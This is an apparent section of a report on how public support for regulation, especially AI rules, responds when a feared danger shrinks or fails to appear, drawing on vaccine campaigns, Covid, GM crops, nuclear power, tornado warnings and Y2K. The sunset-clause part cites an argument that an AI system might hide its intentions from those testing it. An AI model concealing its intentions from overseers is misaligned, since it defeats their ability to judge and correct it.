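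### When should support fall?

These explanations most clearly imply that support should not survive a correction when it rests mainly on the corrected claim. Nyhan and Reifler review earlier experiments in which facts did change opinions on policy, including some on foreign aid, crime and school spending. They also discuss two experiments on welfare by the political scientist James Kuklinski and colleagues. In one, giving people in Illinois a set of facts about welfare had no effect on their opinions. In the other, students said what share of the national budget they thought went to welfare and what share should, and were then told the true share. Their opinions changed. The fact and the opinion concerned almost the same quantity, so there was little room for other reasons to sustain the opinion.

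A large personal burden should have a similar effect, because a person then needs more reasons to support the policy. In the arithmetic above, any single reason was enough. Suppose instead that people support a policy only when the combined weight of their reasons exceeds the burden it places on them. In another invented example, a supporter gives the discredited claim a weight of 5 and all other reasons a total weight of 3. After the correction, this person still supports the restriction if its burden is 2, but not if it is 4. Experiments on corrections cannot show this effect, since participants give up nothing by telling a researcher they support a policy. The results may therefore overstate how well support would hold among people who were paying higher prices or losing work because of a rule.

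Support should also fall if the leaders of both parties drop the policy. Loyal supporters would then have no party position to defend and no prominent politician offering a new reason to support the policy. In 2016, one hostile statement from a campaign chairman left Trump supporters somewhat less persuaded by the crime figures. Months of agreement between rival leaders would have the opposite effect. The leaders would also keep repeating the correction, which matters because half the effect of a single fact-check disappears within a few weeks. Nyhan and Reifler mention research by the political scientist David Redlawsk and colleagues suggesting that people who encounter enough contrary information become anxious and begin to revise their views more rationally. None of the correction experiments kept presenting contrary information for months.

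## What happens to support for regulation when the danger shrinks or never arrives?

When the danger behind a rule shrinks, support for the rule often weakens, but the rule may stay in force. Whether it does depends heavily on who would have to act to end it and how much it burdens the people who live under it. In this respect, other regulations are a better guide to AI rules than wars are, because a government can loosen a rule step by step but cannot partly undo an invasion. The stated justifications held up to very different degrees in the five cases below.

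| Case | Feared harm | What became of the claim | Public support | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination, France, 2009–10 | 16,000 to 40,000 deaths | 342 recorded deaths | Few took the vaccine; distrust of all vaccines rose sharply, then mostly receded | Campaign closed after 11 weeks; France later widened its vaccine mandates |
| Covid-19 restrictions, 2020–22 | Mass deaths and overwhelmed hospitals | True, then the danger shrank | Rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic | Most European governments lifted them by spring 2022 |
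| Limits on genetically modified crops, European Union | Harm to health and nature | Research found no special risk from the technique itself | Low support for the crops | Still in force, with an exemption for some gene-edited plants agreed in 2025 |
| Nuclear moratorium, Germany, 2011 | An accident like Fukushima | No such accident in Germany | Majority for leaving nuclear power in 2011, against the closure in 2023 | Three months became a permanent phase-out |
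| Recombinant DNA rules, United States, from 1976 | Engineered microbes that spread disease | Tests found the risk smaller than feared | Few polls | Relaxed in stages, never abolished |

### Why people may stop asking for more

Polls about regulation often ask whether the government should do more. The answer depends on how much regulation people want and on how much they think they already have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat only while the room is colder than the setting. His model is

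*R* = *P*\* − *P*

where *P*\* is the level of policy people prefer, *P* is the current level, and *R* is their demand for more. Demand can fall because people want less than before, or because the government has supplied some of what they wanted. This pattern is called thermostatic opinion.

Wlezien tested the model on American government spending between 1977 and 1991. Surveys had asked every year whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence and on several social programmes. He measured net support by subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little". Nobody had directly measured the preferred level of spending, *P*\*, so he estimated it for defence from how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

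Each extra 1 per cent of defence funding, after inflation, lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. Each one-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support by 0.66 points that year and 0.60 the next. If nothing else changed, net support rose by about 11.5 points a year. The model therefore predicts that net support would fall by about 10 points (11.5 − 8 × 2.7) in a year in which Congress raised defence funding by 8 per cent and feelings about the Soviet Union stayed the same.

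This estimate comes from only 15 yearly observations, though it barely changed when Wlezien left out the large increases of 1981 and 1982. The effect was much weaker for social programmes, at 0.18 points for each 1 per cent, and people mostly reacted to the total and not to individual programmes. Wlezien thought they heard less about those budgets. People reacted to Congress's decisions and did not react separately when the money was spent. If people respond to regulation the same way, demand for more AI rules could fall soon after a law passes, before anyone can tell whether the law works.

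Demand for regulation can respond to a policy change only if the public notices it. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka said that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to that signal. But a technical standard that no newspaper reports on might leave demand for regulation unchanged.

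An invented example shows why this matters for AI. Suppose regulation can be set at any level from 1 (very loose) to 6 (very strict), and is now at level 2. Of 100 voters, 9 want level 1, 26 want level 2, 40 want level 4 and 25 want level 6. In a poll, 65 would say there is "too little" regulation, the same share as in Annenberg's spring survey on AI. Then a law raises the level to 4, or the 40 voters who wanted level 4 stop believing the main warning and want only level 2, or both.

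| What happens | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 65 | 26 | 9 |
| The law passes and nobody's fear changes | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| No law passes and 40 voters lose their fear | 25 | 66 | 9 |
| The law passes, then 40 voters lose their fear | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The share saying "too little" falls from 65 to 25 in every case, so that number alone can't show whether voters are satisfied or have stopped believing the warning. The other two columns help, but the best check is to ask voters about the danger and the existing law separately. In the second row, more voters want looser rules than stricter ones, yet 65 of the 100 would still choose the new law over a return to level 2.

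Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model describes issues that divide the parties. They propose separate models for nonpartisan issues and for cultural shifts, in which opinion follows a long-term trend as society's values change. Majorities of both American parties want AI regulated, so opinion on AI may not follow the pattern Wlezien found for defence, at least until the parties take opposing sides.

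### France's swine flu campaign

In 2009 France offered everyone a free vaccine against H1N1 swine flu. The vaccine was voluntary, so this was not a restriction, but few official warnings have been so easy to compare with the outcome. In May the national health surveillance institute estimated that 8 to 20 million people could catch the virus. The government assumed that it would kill 2 in every 1,000 of them, twice the rate for seasonal flu, which gave 16,000 to 40,000 deaths. *Rapport d'information* (Milon, 2011), a Senate report on a study by the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, puts the recorded deaths at 342. The auditors could not find the source of the 2 in 1,000 figure.

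The infection forecast was about right. According to evidence given to an Assemblée nationale inquiry, 8 to 15 million people had been infected by January 2010. If so, the fatality rate based on recorded deaths was roughly 50 to 90 times lower than the government assumed, although counting deaths that doctors never attributed to the virus would narrow the gap.

Supporters of the campaign could not plausibly credit the vaccine with the difference. Only 5.4 million people took it, 8.5 per cent of the population, while planners had designed for 75 per cent. The main campaign opened on 12 November, after the epidemic had begun and too late to stop the virus from spreading. Milon thought advice on hand-washing had probably slowed the spread a little, but that would have reduced infections, and the forecast's error was in how many infected people would die.

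Most French people already doubted the warning about swine flu well before events contradicted it. A survey of 2,253 adults in late November 2009 found that 17 per cent had taken the vaccine or intended to (Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues, 2010, *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population*). The auditors concluded that uptake was low mainly because the French had never seen the virus as a serious threat. The government kept describing it as a major threat even after there was evidence that the illness was usually mild. By February 2010, 57 per cent thought the authorities had talked about swine flu too much.

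The loss of support extended beyond one vaccine. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) compared three large telephone surveys. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from 8.5 per cent in 2000 to 9.6 per cent in 2005 and 38.2 per cent in the survey from October 2009 to June 2010.

A failed forecast cannot explain all of this rise. The share was already 31 per cent in October 2009, before the mass campaign opened and before people could see from the winter wave how mild the illness would be. Only 272 people were surveyed that month, but even allowing for chance, most of the increase had already happened. Nobody had asked the question since 2005, so the researchers could not tell when the rise began. The share peaked at 40 to 41 per cent in December and January, while the French media accused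 the authorities of exaggerating and opposition parties attacked the government. By June it was back to 31 per cent.

*Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* lists other grievances: the cost of the campaign, the secrecy around the vaccine purchases, doubts about the vaccines' safety, and conflicts of interest among official advisers. The campaign also left out family doctors, whom many patients would have asked for advice. France had ordered 94 million doses, eventually bought 44 million, and used about 6 million. People could be angry about that whether or not they had believed the forecast.

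About 1.9 per cent of adults opposed every vaccine in both 2000 and 2010 (0.22 × 8.5 and 0.05 × 38.2), while the share with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from 8.5 to 38.2 per cent. Within that unfavourable group, the share opposed to every vaccine fell from 22 to 5 per cent. Half of the group in 2010 named the swine flu vaccine without prompting. So the episode mostly added people who were annoyed about one vaccine and said so when asked about vaccination in general.

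Most of the lost support for vaccination in France returned, but slowly. Vaux, Gautier and colleagues (2024) report in *Évolution de l'adhésion vaccinale en France et facteurs associés* that the share in favour fell from 91.1 per cent in 2000 to 61.2 per cent in 2010, then rose to 78.8 per cent in 2014 and 83.7 per cent in 2023. Santé publique France's *Vaccination* (2025) gives 80 per cent for 2024, but the agency had begun to collect some answers online, which makes small changes hard to interpret. Fourteen years after the campaign, support was still about 11 points below its level in 2000. Later disputes, including the one over Covid-19 vaccines, may account for part of that gap.

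### When distrust produced a stricter rule

France responded to this distrust with a law in December 2017 that raised the number of vaccines required for young children from three to eleven. Lévy-Bruhl, Desenclos and colleagues (2018) explain in *Extension of French vaccination mandates* that a citizens' consultation had also considered making all vaccines voluntary. But in a 2016 survey, 13 per cent said that they would not, or probably would not, give their child the three required vaccines if these became optional. The committee took that as a warning against lifting the requirement. Other research found that people saw voluntary vaccines as less important, so dropping the requirement could have persuaded some parents that the danger had gone.

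In *Population perception of mandatory childhood vaccination programme before its implementation, France, 2017*, a survey of 3,222 people, 64.5 per cent agreed with the wider mandates and 56.9 per cent considered them authoritarian, so at least a fifth must have held both views. *Assessment of the impact of the extension of vaccination mandates* (Lévy-Bruhl, Fonteneau and colleagues, 2019) reports that vaccination rates had risen after a year, including for children and vaccines that the law did not cover.

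People's behaviour also differed from their beliefs during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fewer than half of French people surveyed in December 2020 intended to take a Covid-19 vaccine, yet more than 90 per cent of adults eventually had one (*The Influence of Social Media and Institutional Trust on Vaccine Hesitancy*). In between, the government introduced a health pass, which made ordinary life difficult without a vaccination or a recent test. High compliance with a rule is therefore poor evidence that people believe the reason for it.

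### Covid-19: danger, fatigue and cost

Covid-19 restrictions are a different case because the warning behind them was broadly right and the danger shrank later, as people gained immunity. The best evidence on what happened to support comes from *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, which followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands through six surveys between December 2020 and March 2022. The surveys covered distancing, avoiding crowds, wearing masks on public transport, and testing and staying at home when ill. Support was high at the start and then, for most measures, rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules. People's reported behavior changed much less.

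This doesn't necessarily contradict the thermostat model, which predicts less demand for restrictions when governments impose more of them. The Dutch researchers asked whether people supported the measures, not whether they wanted more. Rising infections also led governments to tighten the rules and made people want stricter ones. Without an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the infections.

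*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which people became less willing to accept a lockdown mainly as its duration increased, and cared little about how extensive or inflexible it was. Actual American support for distancing, however, dropped between April and June 2020 and then stayed stable until November. In Britain, most people kept supporting the rules but felt less strongly about them.

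Researchers have called the weariness behind such changes pandemic fatigue. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* summarises surveys in seven European countries and the United States, which found that fatigue grew with time, with stricter policy, and when the pandemic became less severe. The last finding suggests that people tire of a burden faster when they see less reason for it. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found that fatigue in Denmark and Germany rose from October 2020 to March 2021 but had fallen by September, so a restriction that people find tiresome in its first year may not lose their support permanently.

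*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* tracked the same individuals in four Western democracies. When someone's sense of burden during the pandemic grew, their support for the political system tended to fall, and they became more likely to believe and share misinformation. Their solidarity with other people did not fall. The danger was real, so a correct warning does not protect a government from losing support when it acts on that warning.

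The causes can be roughly separated. Changing danger seems to explain most of the rise and fall in Dutch support, while the length and burden of the restrictions explain why some support weakened even when the danger remained. Party conflict mattered most in the United States, where Republicans and Democrats disagreed early on about how dangerous the virus was. Its effect is harder to isolate in other countries.

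### Rules that no longer needed the danger

European limits on genetically modified (GM) crops show how a rule can outlast the evidence for its original justification. In the late 1990s several governments blocked new approvals, citing possible harm to health and the environment, and no new crop was approved until 2004. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Public support for GM food still fell, from 27 per cent in 2005 to 23 per cent in 2010, according to Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey.

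Many people opposed GM food for a reason that safety research could not address. In the 2010 survey, 70 per cent said that GM food was fundamentally unnatural. That is a judgement about what food should be, much like the view that only humans should decide on loans or parole. Opposition also required little sacrifice, because European shops had plenty of other food and farmers could still import GM soya for animal feed. Someone who doubted the danger therefore had little to gain from campaigning to change the rules.

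The law then moved in the same direction as the public's reasons. Since 2015, EU member states have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land use or the effect on local farming, without showing that it is dangerous. More than half of them did so within months. Because these bans don't depend on safety claims, new research showing that the crops are safe doesn't undermine them.

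The European Union eventually loosened its GM rules, but only for a new category of plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the GM rules covered plants altered by gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt most gene-edited plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding. Crops with genes from other species stay under the old rules, so politicians could support the change without telling voters that their fears about GM food had been wrong.

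Germany's nuclear phase-out survived a change in public opinion. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. Days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it suspended the extension for three months and shut down the oldest reactors. In May, the national reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power loss. Parliament still voted in June to close all the plants by 2022.

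*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the EA Forum, cites Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima as an example of a temporary moratorium that became a permanent ban. The moratorium did become permanent, but Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, after decades of protest, and had departed from that policy only in 2010, when it extended the lives of its reactors. Fukushima returned the country to a policy that already had supporters, whose reasons did not depend on the accident. A temporary AI pause would be more likely to become permanent if a movement that wanted a permanent ban already existed.

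Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent called the closure wrong and 34 per cent called it right. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut Germany's gas supply and raised energy prices, so the cost of the phase-out had changed far more than the evidence about reactor safety. The government had kept the reactors running for a few extra months because of the crisis but did not reverse the law. By then the operators had planned for closure for more than a decade, and a reversal would have needed new fuel and staff as well as a vote.

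### How the recombinant DNA rules were relaxed

Recombinant DNA techniques, which join genetic material from different organisms, raised fears that engineered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to voluntarily stop some of these experiments. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists replaced the pause with graded precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, made these precautions binding conditions for its grants. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria.

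This design let researchers continue their work while they tested whether the feared danger was real. For example, they found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH relaxed its conditions in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, but the conditions still apply to institutions that receive its funding. The experiments served the same purpose as the second inspection in the bridge example.

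The public had little influence on the rules for recombinant DNA research, and pollsters seldom asked about them. The clearest public test came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976 to hold off on the riskier work. A board of local residents heard evidence for several months and then allowed the research with some extra safeguards. Several bills to regulate the research nationally failed in Congress. If one had passed, relaxing the precautions might have required another act of Congress, whereas the NIH could revise its own conditions as results came in.

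### What expiry dates did

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters must win a vote to keep the law, rather than opponents having to win one to repeal it. In the invented example above, 65 of 100 voters preferred the new law to the old one, so a vote to repeal it should fail. With a sunset clause, the same law could still expire if the legislature were deadlocked.

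Similarly, Congress passed a ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it lapsed in September 2004 although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Expiry dates can also have little effect for a long time. Congress set end dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended them repeatedly until 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension.

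The British Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a two-year limit and a review every six months. Members of Parliament renewed it at each review, the first time by 330 votes to 24, and most of its remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022. But the lockdowns in England relied mainly on a 1984 public health law with no end date. Parliament also used other legislation to make some of the temporary measures permanent, including wider use of video links in courts. The two-year limit removed emergency powers that the government no longer needed, and there is little sign that it ended any restriction early.

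The French vaccine mandates were also supposed to be temporary, but the law set no end date. Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues wrote that the mandates should last until public confidence returned, and that regular surveys would guide the decision. Confidence has risen since 2016, when almost a quarter of adults had an unfavourable view of vaccination, but the government has kept the mandates and added more meningitis vaccines in 2025. Higher confidence can be a reason to lift the mandates, since they may no longer be needed, or to keep them, since they may be working.

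Many proposed AI pauses, including the temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll, would end when a condition is met, not on a set date. The EA Forum post, which opposes a long pause, argues that such a moratorium would be extended by default, because an AI system might hide its intentions and no known method could prove that it did not. It estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

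The post's examples do not show how often temporary bans become permanent, because the author chose them by hand. One is also less clear-cut than it seems, since the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests, and the 1963 treaty followed a new round of explosions. The argument about proof is stronger. The recombinant DNA rules loosened because researchers could test specific fears one at a time and an agency could act on each result. A pause that ends only when someone proves AI safe in general has no such intermediate steps, so it could continue long after most people had stopped worrying, or end abruptly when a new government lost patience with it.

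## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

People who have lived through a false alarm tend to trust the next warning a little less, but most still act on it. Researchers call a drop in response caused by earlier false alarms the cry-wolf effect. It is easiest to find in laboratories, where groups differ only in the false alarms they receive. Studies of real storms disagree about whether it exists. Storms are still a better test than France's swine flu campaign, because weather services issue thousands of warnings and record which ones came true. In France, the effect of the failed forecast is hard to separate from anger about cost and secrecy.

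### Shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the first systematic experiments on false alarms, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called the threat off, and then measured how they reacted to a new threat. The first false alarm reduced their fear. But people can become less afraid without taking fewer precautions, and Breznitz tried to separate the two effects. In one experiment, he gave three warnings over three minutes and let people protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who did so acted straight after the first warning. He suspected that the timing of this decision linked fear to behaviour, so in the next experiment he put people under time pressure.

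In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students managed an imaginary road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them bare cost $5,000 if it froze. By the shepherd's rule that acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds *c*/*L*, students should have salted when the chance of freezing exceeded 20 per cent. Most of the students also had a computer aid that advised them when to salt. Depending on the group, it advised salting once the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent.

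The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The results below come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which first reported the experiment. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students followed the advice no more often than students without it would have matched it by chance.

| Aid advises salt at | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
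|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The group with the most false alarms trusted the aid less and followed it less than the group at 20 per cent. A press release on the paper, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, describes this cry-wolf effect as moderate in size. But cutting false alarms from 64 to 60 per cent made no clear difference. At 53 per cent the advice stopped influencing students at all, probably because the aid had given no warning on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze. Forecasters who warn less often to protect their reputation can damage it by missing real hazards.

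Telling students the probability worked better. Among those with the 20 per cent threshold, compliance was 1.20 for students who saw the advice and the chance of freezing, and 1.11 for those who saw only the advice. The decisions of students who saw both also cost less. LeClerc suggests that people are less likely to see a wrong forecast as a mistake when it comes with a probability, since they don't expect a 20 per cent chance to come true every time. In an earlier experiment without probabilities, students followed the aid for an average of three nights before giving up on it. In another, students who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

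The students played for small prizes, and the false-alarm rates ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent. None of them faced a rate as high as 99 per cent, which warnings of a rare catastrophe might have.

### Hurricanes and tornadoes

In 1996 hurricanes Bertha and Fran both headed for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42 per cent had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran, even though the first evacuation had proved unnecessary. Fran was the stronger storm, and perhaps still more people would have left without the earlier false alarm. But 76 per cent had done the same thing both times, which fits the idea that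 people mostly follow a settled view of their own risk.

Twenty-one per cent of respondents said they would not leave for a future hurricane. Most of this group thought their home was safe, and only a few blamed recent false alarms. Four in five had stayed put for both storms. *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006) summarises a review by Earl Baker of surveys after at least twelve hurricanes from 1961 to 1989. The review similarly found that the great majority of people who evacuated needlessly would leave again.

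Trust in officials seemed to hold up less well than behaviour. When Dow and Cutter asked which sources were reliable, 6 to 8 per cent named the governor's office and 15 to 18 per cent the Weather Channel. Dow described this as a significant loss of credibility for officials. The researchers had no interviews from before the storms, so they could not tell whether the cause was the false alarms or people getting cable television.

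Tornadoes are a harder test, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and people have only minutes to react. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, after adjusting for the strength of the tornado, the length of the warning and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths.

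In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and matched each one to their county's actual false-alarm record. That record did not predict whether people had taken shelter or other protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who pay close attention to warnings both notice the false ones and respond to the rest.

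Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which don't show how people responded to warnings. Lim and colleagues asked people what they did but didn't know how quickly they did it. Both results could be right if false alarms make people pause to check. Collienne Becker, who lives below a dam in Carnation, Washington, said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that after repeated false alarms from the dam's siren, she would wait to find out whether the next one was real. She could still truthfully say in a survey that she had responded, so the survey could miss her delay.

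People also do not count false alarms the way forecasters do. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and others of 804 Americans in counties that had recently had tornado warnings. Some respondents treated a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, while others thought a false alarm meant that someone had set off the siren by accident. A county's official record of false alarms did not predict how often people there thought alarms were false, but people in counties with more false alarms on record were less likely to take protective action. False alarms that people did not notice are unlikely to have discouraged them, so these counties may differ in some other way.

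The counties in the 2019 study also had very similar records. On average about 87 per cent of their warnings had been false, and for about 30 per cent of respondents every warning in the previous five years had been false. Comparing bad records with slightly worse ones can easily miss an effect. Reviewers also tend to classify mixed results as showing either an effect or no effect. Lim and colleagues list the road-salting experiment among the studies that found no effect, although it did find one when false alarms fell from 68 to 64 per cent, but not when they fell from 64 to 60.

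There is probably a cry-wolf effect, but it is probably small compared with the effect of how dangerous the threat looks. American forecasters have acted as if it matters. Since 2012 they have given fewer false tornado alarms, but have missed more tornadoes and warned people later as a result. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they had only raised the threshold for a warning, not become more skilful. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit.

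### The earthquake that had a date

Iben Browning, a scientist from New Mexico, gave a 50-50 chance that a major earthquake would strike near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but news coverage spread it anyway. Schools in parts of four states closed, insurers sold a great many earthquake policies, and some people packed their valuables and left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Party Time for Those Unshaken by Quake Alert* (1990), but no major earthquake struck.

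Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major questioned a panel of residents. According to Mileti and colleagues' summary of the results, 46.7 per cent said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7 per cent said they would pay more, which leaves roughly a third whose attention had not changed. Atwood and Major thought that news organisations had contributed substantially to the loss of belief but had escaped blame for it. *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, another of their articles, reported that some people rated the news messages as less believable afterwards and others rated them as more believable.

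A net loss of 30 points is much larger than anything in the hurricane interviews. It is also larger than in New Zealand, where Horizon Research's *Will you believe official warnings in future?* (2017) found that between 8 and 11 per cent of adults were less likely to believe future warnings after a run of cyclone and tsunami alerts. Those alerts came from official agencies, and people still feel that the danger was real when a cyclone weakens or turns, whereas Browning's prediction came from one person, named one date and failed completely.

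Paying less attention to predictions like Browning's was also sensible, because nobody can predict the day of an earthquake. It would be a problem if people applied the same lesson to seismologists, who say only that the New Madrid fault will produce another large earthquake at some point. Eight years after the failed prediction, the Southeast Missourian (1998) reported a study by the sociologist John Farley, which concluded that residents were not very worried about a major earthquake there. They remembered the prediction as a failure. But people in most places with an old fault would probably be calm after eight quiet years, even without a failed prediction.

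### How often should a good warning fail?

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes as worldspiritsockpuppet, objects to the idea that a false alarm is shameful. She argues that most good warnings of rare disasters come to nothing, yet people behave as though everyone gets one chance to raise an alarm. Several people have asked her whether those who worry about AI cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She thinks she was wrong to only reassure them that nobody had, because in doing so she accepted that a single such warning would have been shameful. If people think this way, those who see a real but unlikely danger will keep quiet until it is undeniable.

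She admits that her argument could excuse any alarmist, because one quiet year can't disprove a claim that the danger was only one in a hundred. She proposes scoring many predictions from the same person or movement. If their one-in-a-hundred warnings are accurate, about one in a hundred should come true.

The shepherd's neighbours may still have good reason to stay at home. Suppose a wolf would harm the shepherd 100 times as much as raising the alarm does, but would harm each neighbour only 10 times as much as running up the hill, since most of the sheep belong to the shepherd. The shepherd should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 per cent, but the neighbours should come only when it is above 10 per cent. If one alarm in twenty is real, the shepherd is right to shout and the neighbours are right to ignore him. They can do so without thinking him a liar, because they have learned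 how often a wolf comes and have less to lose than he does.

A weaker response after false alarms can mean that people have lost trust in the warnings or that they have correctly estimated the odds, which makes the cry-wolf studies harder to interpret. People who agree on the odds can also disagree about a restriction. A scientist who fears extinction and a small company that has to pay for a licence could both put the chance at 2 per cent and still disagree about the rule. Telling people the probability, as LeClerc and Joslyn did with the road-salting advice, at least lets them apply their own thresholds.

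### What a quiet year should change

Probability theory gives a standard for how much trust a forecaster should lose. Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at *a* per year and another puts it at *b*, and that someone starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. After *n* years without a disaster, that person's belief in the first forecaster should be

(1 − *a*)ⁿ / [(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *b*)ⁿ]

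A person starts out believing two forecasters equally, one who puts the risk at 10 per cent a year and one who puts it at 1 per cent. The chance of five quiet years is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if the first is right and 0.99⁵ = 0.95 if the second is. After five quiet years, belief in the first forecaster falls from 50 per cent to 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95), or about 38 per cent. If the first forecaster had said 90 per cent, a single quiet year would have cut that belief to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9 per cent. The last column of the table gives the risk this person should expect in the coming year, which is the average of the two forecasts weighted by belief in each.

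| First forecaster says | Quiet years | Belief in first forecaster | Risk expected next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% a year | 5 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10% a year | 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 10% a year | 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 90% a year | 0 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 90% a year | 1 | 9% | 9.2% |

Five quiet years should lower the expected risk by only about a fifth. Someone who wanted a restriction because the loss would be a hundred times its cost, and who thought it would remove the whole risk, would still want it after twenty quiet years. A person who drops all support after five is overreacting, unless they had thought the restriction barely worth its cost. A person who trusts the forecaster who gave a 90 per cent chance as firmly after a quiet year as before is making a worse mistake. Browning's 50-50 forecast is an intermediate case. Someone who thought he and the seismologists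 were equally likely to be right should have lowered his chance of being right to about one in three when the day passed without an earthquake.

These figures assume that the yearly risk stays the same and that nobody did anything to prevent the disaster. With a new technology, the risk may rise as the technology improves, in which case we can learn little from early years without a disaster.

### The prevention paradox and the year 2000

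Suppose that a restriction is in force and that it removes four fifths of the danger. The first forecaster now expects 2 per cent a year and the second 0.2 per cent. After five quiet years, belief in the first should fall from 50 per cent to about 48, which is hardly any change at all. This is the prevention paradox in numbers: the better a precaution works, the less anyone can learn from the calm that follows it. (Epidemiologists, following Geoffrey Rose, use the phrase for something else, that a measure can help a population a great deal while offering little to each person who takes part.)

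The Y2K problem is the usual example. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars to find and repair them. Only scattered failures followed. Equipment that processed data from American spy satellites broke down for a time, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because it miscalculated their ages.

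Programmers who had repaired the Y2K bug complained that people now called it a hoax. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and had come through about as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this argument in detail and concluded that much of the money had gone on needless work. Comparing countries in this way is the right kind of evidence, but it does not settle the matter, because countries that started late could use software that American suppliers had already repaired, and many depended less on computers. The bug was real, but it probably did not justify everything that governments and companies spent on it.

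Polls suggest that Y2K's quiet outcome did not surprise most Americans. About a third told Gallup at the end of 1998 that they expected major problems, but after a year of hearing that repairs were going well, fewer than one in ten still did by December 1999. Pollsters soon lost interest, and no well-known survey followed the same people to see whether they trusted the next computer warning less. People who watched the repairs being made could at least see a possible reason why little went wrong. If a safety test quietly kept a dangerous AI system off the market, the public would have much less evidence of why no harm occurred.

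### After a failed prophecy

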